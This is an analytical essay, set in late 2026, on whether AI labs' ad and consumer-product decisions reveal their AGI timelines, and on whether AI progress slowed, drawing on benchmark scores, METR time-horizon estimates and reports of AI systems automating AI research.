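Amodei's essay of September 12 suggests that he takes the short timeline seriously. He argued that slowing down could greatly reduce the danger if it added "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Someone who thought those capabilities were thirty years away would probably not argue for one more year. But Amodei gave up little by making this argument. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, while any broader slowdown has to include the rest of the industry.

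### Compute contracts that run to 2045

By November 10, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Some of the payments run to 2045.

Long contracts for compute fit almost any AGI timeline, so a data center lease that ends in 2045 does not count against a short one, even if OpenAI's 2030 ad forecast does. An ad business would still need human shoppers after AGI, while a data center would be at least as useful to a company with AGI as to one without it.

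The payments due soon are better evidence of how sure Anthropic is. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its current annual revenue. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and has since raised about $105 billion more from the listing and a private sale of shares to business partners. That is enough to cover the year's payments three times over, even with no revenue.

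This is the caution that Amodei described to Patel. OpenAI, which has much larger losses, relies partly on ad revenue for financial protection, while Anthropic relies on money raised from shareholders.

### Google can afford to wait

We can't infer Hassabis's timeline from Google's ad business, because other people started that business before his lab existed. Google began selling search ads in 2000 and bought DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis has the longer timeline and the bigger ad business behind him, which seems to fit the critics' argument, but he didn't choose the business or its size.

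He does have some say over Gemini, and in January 2026 he said Google had no plans for ads there. By then Google was already showing ads in other AI products. It had added them to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, in the US in October 2024, and in 2025 it began bringing them to AI Mode, a more chatbot-like version of search. Someone asking about hiking boots could see an ad in AI Mode but not in Gemini. Google's view of AGI can't explain that difference, since the same company runs both products on its own models.

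Google's plans for shopping were also similar to OpenAI's. In January 2026 Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared format for purchases made through AI, which it had developed with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others. It planned to use the protocol for a checkout in AI Mode and Gemini. OpenAI had tried its own version, Instant Checkout, four months earlier.

Gemini reaches about three-quarters as many people in the US as ChatGPT, by Emarketer's forecast, so Google has a large audience for ads there. It can afford not to show them any because search brings in enough to pay for Gemini. Keeping Gemini ad-free may even help Google, since ads in ChatGPT give users a reason to try a rival without them. Google could therefore keep ads out of Gemini for several years for commercial reasons, then start selling them even if no one there had changed their mind about AGI.

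### Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Meta does not fit the pattern. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was in sight. Two months later he said he would rather risk misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars than be unprepared if it came early. Yet almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising. It launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, five days before OpenAI launched Sora, and in December 2025 it began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads to show them.

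Meta had billions of users and a mature ad business long before it set out to build superintelligence, so its ads are as weak as Google's as evidence about its timeline. Meta's ad business supports Altman's claim that consumer products can pay for compute. At OpenAI that is still mostly a forecast, but Meta already uses ad revenue to build data centers.

Musk is harder to explain. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. In April 2024 he had thought this would probably happen within two years. His AI company, xAI, also owns the social network X. In August 2025 he told advertisers that xAI's chatbot, Grok, would show ads among its answers to help pay for chips. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

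The ads matter less than SpaceX's later decision to rent out its chips. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for compute over terms that run into 2029. Payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expected in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). That is about $37 billion a year, an amount OpenAI doesn't expect its ads to earn until 2029.

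The chip rental supports the critics' argument better than Sora or shopping does. The critics had to guess how much research OpenAI gave up to run a video app, but xAI can't use the chips that Anthropic rents. A company that expected to build a machine smarter than any person within two years, and wanted to get there first, would seem to have a better use for those chips than helping a competitor.

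Even so, the deal doesn't prove that Musk's forecast is insincere. SpaceX may have more chips than its researchers can use well, or it may need the cash more than the experiments. The money starts arriving at once, so the deal would pass the payback formula on any timeline. Popst defends Google's chip rentals in the same way, though the defense is stronger there because Hassabis doesn't claim to be two years from AGI.

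Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, announced in 2024 that it would have one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence, and would avoid the distraction of ordinary product cycles. Sutskever, one of its co-founders, told Patel in November 2025 that an AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. By the critics' reasoning, a lab with that timeline should be selling products in the meantime.

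But Sutskever's reasoning agrees with theirs. He told Patel that the plan of going straight to superintelligence might change, partly because timelines might turn out to be long. He evidently thinks that a long wait is a reason to sell products and a short one is a reason not to. His company has been able to go without products because it is much smaller than the other labs. It had raised about $3 billion by then, which would have covered less than a month of OpenAI's spending in 2026.

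### How much six labs can tell us

Three of the six labs belong to larger companies that already had their own businesses, so their ads reflect decisions made for other reasons. The other three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, started with no consumer business, and their leaders chose what to build. Ranking these three from shortest to longest timeline doesn't give the same order as ranking them from least to most diversified. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six, because three labs can be ranked in six orders.

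OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful pair to compare. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, neither company has a parent, and the leaders of both talk as though AGI is very close or already here. Yet OpenAI sells ads and Anthropic mocks them, so something other than their stated timelines must explain the difference. The obvious possible explanations are financial.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
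| Share of US internet users, 2026 forecast | 36.6% | 5.4% |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Loss, third quarter of 2026 | about $11 billion | $0.6 billion (operating) |
| Estimated cost of free users, 2026 | about $6 billion | under $0.4 billion |
| Yearly ad revenue at ChatGPT's August rate per user | $1 billion | about $0.15 billion |

OpenAI has nearly seven times the audience and loses far more money, so ads are worth much more to it. Someone could guess from these figures alone which company would sell ads, without knowing when either expects AGI.

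A critic can reply that stated timelines are the wrong thing to compare, because the dispute is about whether Altman and his colleagues mean what they say. Amodei may really expect AGI soon while Altman doesn't, and the ads may reflect that. The comparison can't rule this out, but it doesn't support it either, since the figures in the table would lead to the same result if both men privately expected AGI in the same month.

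OpenAI has a large audience partly because it gave free users its good models, and Anthropic has a small one partly because it concentrated on programmers and businesses. Those choices might reflect different beliefs about AGI. If Altman thinks models will become interchangeable and users will be the lasting asset, he would try to attract users. If Amodei thinks the lab whose AI first improves itself will pull ahead, he would sell to programmers, whose work is closest to what that AI would do. Both men could hold these views and expect AGI in the same year, because the views differ on who will profit from it.

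Following one lab over several years would be a better test than comparing six at once, and Anthropic is now the easiest to follow. As a public company it must publish quarterly results, which show whether its free users are becoming expensive and whether its cash is running down. If it started selling ads while neither was happening, and Amodei was still predicting AGI within three years, the critics would have a much better case than they have against OpenAI.

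## Did AI progress slow after the labs turned to consumer products?

If OpenAI launched Sora because its leaders had seen that progress was ending, its next models should have disappointed. Newport claimed only that the technology was not powerful enough to remake the world all at once, which is still true at the end of 2026. Other critics went further, and one argued in 2025 that the returns from training on ever more data had stalled and that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, were too inefficient to scale. That claim can be checked against the models released since.

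### The capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI built it because any single test usually becomes too easy for the best models within one to three years. The table shows the scores of some models that set a new record.

| Released | Model | Lab | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 |
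| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 167 |

The record rose 17 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates a trend of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. So the pace after Sora was about the same as before, or slightly faster.

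The critics had some evidence of a slowdown when they wrote. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro in early October, the record rose by only 3.2 points, or about 7 points a year, which is half the usual rate. But most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points either way, so a difference of a few points over half a year may be noise. In the eleven months after GPT-5 Pro, the record rose at about 18 points a year.

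The evidence also goes against the idea that reasoning models could not scale. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability, and that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, well before OpenAI had a video app.

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set in between and cut it to 43 problems, so the two scores don't cover quite the same questions, but the corrections could explain only part of such a large rise.

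The index suggests that OpenAI's lead shrank. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 144.4, more than five points behind GPT-5. Ten months later Claude Fable 5 held the record by less than a point, and OpenAI took it back in September. This is weak evidence for critics' claim that consumer products distracted OpenAI, since OpenAI's own models kept improving at the usual rate and Anthropic may have had more catching up to do. But it fits that claim better than it fits a general stall in AI progress.

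### Why METR's chart is hard to read

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times how long skilled people take to finish a set of software tasks, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates of 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later.

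The apparent fourfold gain in half a year is uncertain, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the upper limit is mostly guesswork. The same problem affects Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. It reached roughly 16 hours, at the edge of what the tasks can measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

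The chart is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up in 2026, but better evidence that it didn't stop, because even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 is above the central estimate for GPT-5.

A model that succeeds half the time is also far from reliable. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* that the model had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus makes this his main complaint about the excitement over Mythos. He adds that the tasks are all software development, and that much of the recent gain probably came from giving models tools such as code interpreters.

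Marcus's last point would support a narrower version of the claim that progress stalled. If larger models alone had stopped bringing big gains, and labs had kept improving AI by other means, the critics of scaling would be right about the method but wrong that progress had stalled. The consumer products wouldn't be evidence either way, since a lab could sell ads whichever method was working.

### What the labs say about AI doing AI research

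OpenAI and Anthropic both say their models now do a good deal of the work of building the next ones. This matters for timelines because an AI that could do all of that work might improve itself quickly.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern still needs help, though. The post also reports that over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

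An update that OpenAI published on November 18 has newer figures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the main ones:

- For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.
- For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.
- Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software for running models.

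OpenAI warned that employees may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved, so the figures don't measure the models alone. Researchers told the company that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex. The article also reports that OpenAI's own version of the capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, close to the rate in Epoch's public scores.

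Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and people still supervise the work. It also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, a surprisingly modest result given the 26%.

### An outside check on Anthropic

Two months later, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and had interviewed about fifteen employees. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

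METR had reason to investigate for itself. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the report's evidence was a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too vague. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of an August risk report understated how much the company's work was speeding up.

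Outsiders can't check METR's finding either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that sharing exactly what drives the speedup would give others "a road map" for going faster.

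METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other labs' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026) and that tasks with easily checked answers may exaggerate real progress.

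Someone who doubts that the pace of progress doubled can reasonably conclude that it became somewhat faster. Even the lowest estimate is above 1, so none of METR's figures suggests a stall. Of the big labs, Anthropic had the least to do with consumer products, so a critic could say that its progress sped up because it was more focused. Epoch's scores can't show whether that is right, because Anthropic started from behind.

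### Research tasks outside the benchmarks

The most serious reason for doubt is that benchmark results may not carry over fully to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own researchers use AI. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools.

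Forecasters often estimate a model's time horizon from its score on the capability index, counting five points as one doubling. Naam says this method gives nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts imply, so the gap is widening.

This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that extend METR's chart. It is a weaker reason to think progress has stalled, because in the same OpenAI data the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Agents can get much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones. Reliability probably matters more to a business deciding whether to replace an employee.

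METR has also found that agents add little on a problem that experts have already worked over. It asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest in which volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates, with some uncertainty, that people spend roughly $2,500 on each further 1% gain. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from the following spring, made small gains of about 1% and 1.5% where the older models had failed.

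Patel's doubt about whether AI can learn on the job also still looks sound. In July 2026 Epoch AI released a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether a model gets better at a hard task by attempting it. The first results suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### What the experts expect

Many experts still put AGI decades away. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier than in the survey a year before. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, so both dates are rough.

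Those researchers answered before any of the models in the table above existed, but a more recent panel was hardly more optimistic. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, said 2047. The survey counted AI as AGI only if it could beat a top professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

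The index doesn't contradict the experts, because nobody knows what score would amount to AGI. At 16 points a year, it might reach that score in 2028, or it might keep rising for twenty years while agents still need someone to check their work.

The progress since 2025 doesn't show what OpenAI's leaders privately expected when they launched Sora. Labs see their models before the public does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. OpenAI's leaders probably had early results in the autumn of 2025 for the model that raised the record by about two points that December, so they are unlikely to have turned to video because they had seen their research fail. But Altman could have foreseen the whole rise that followed and still have thought that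 AGI was either two or fifteen years away.
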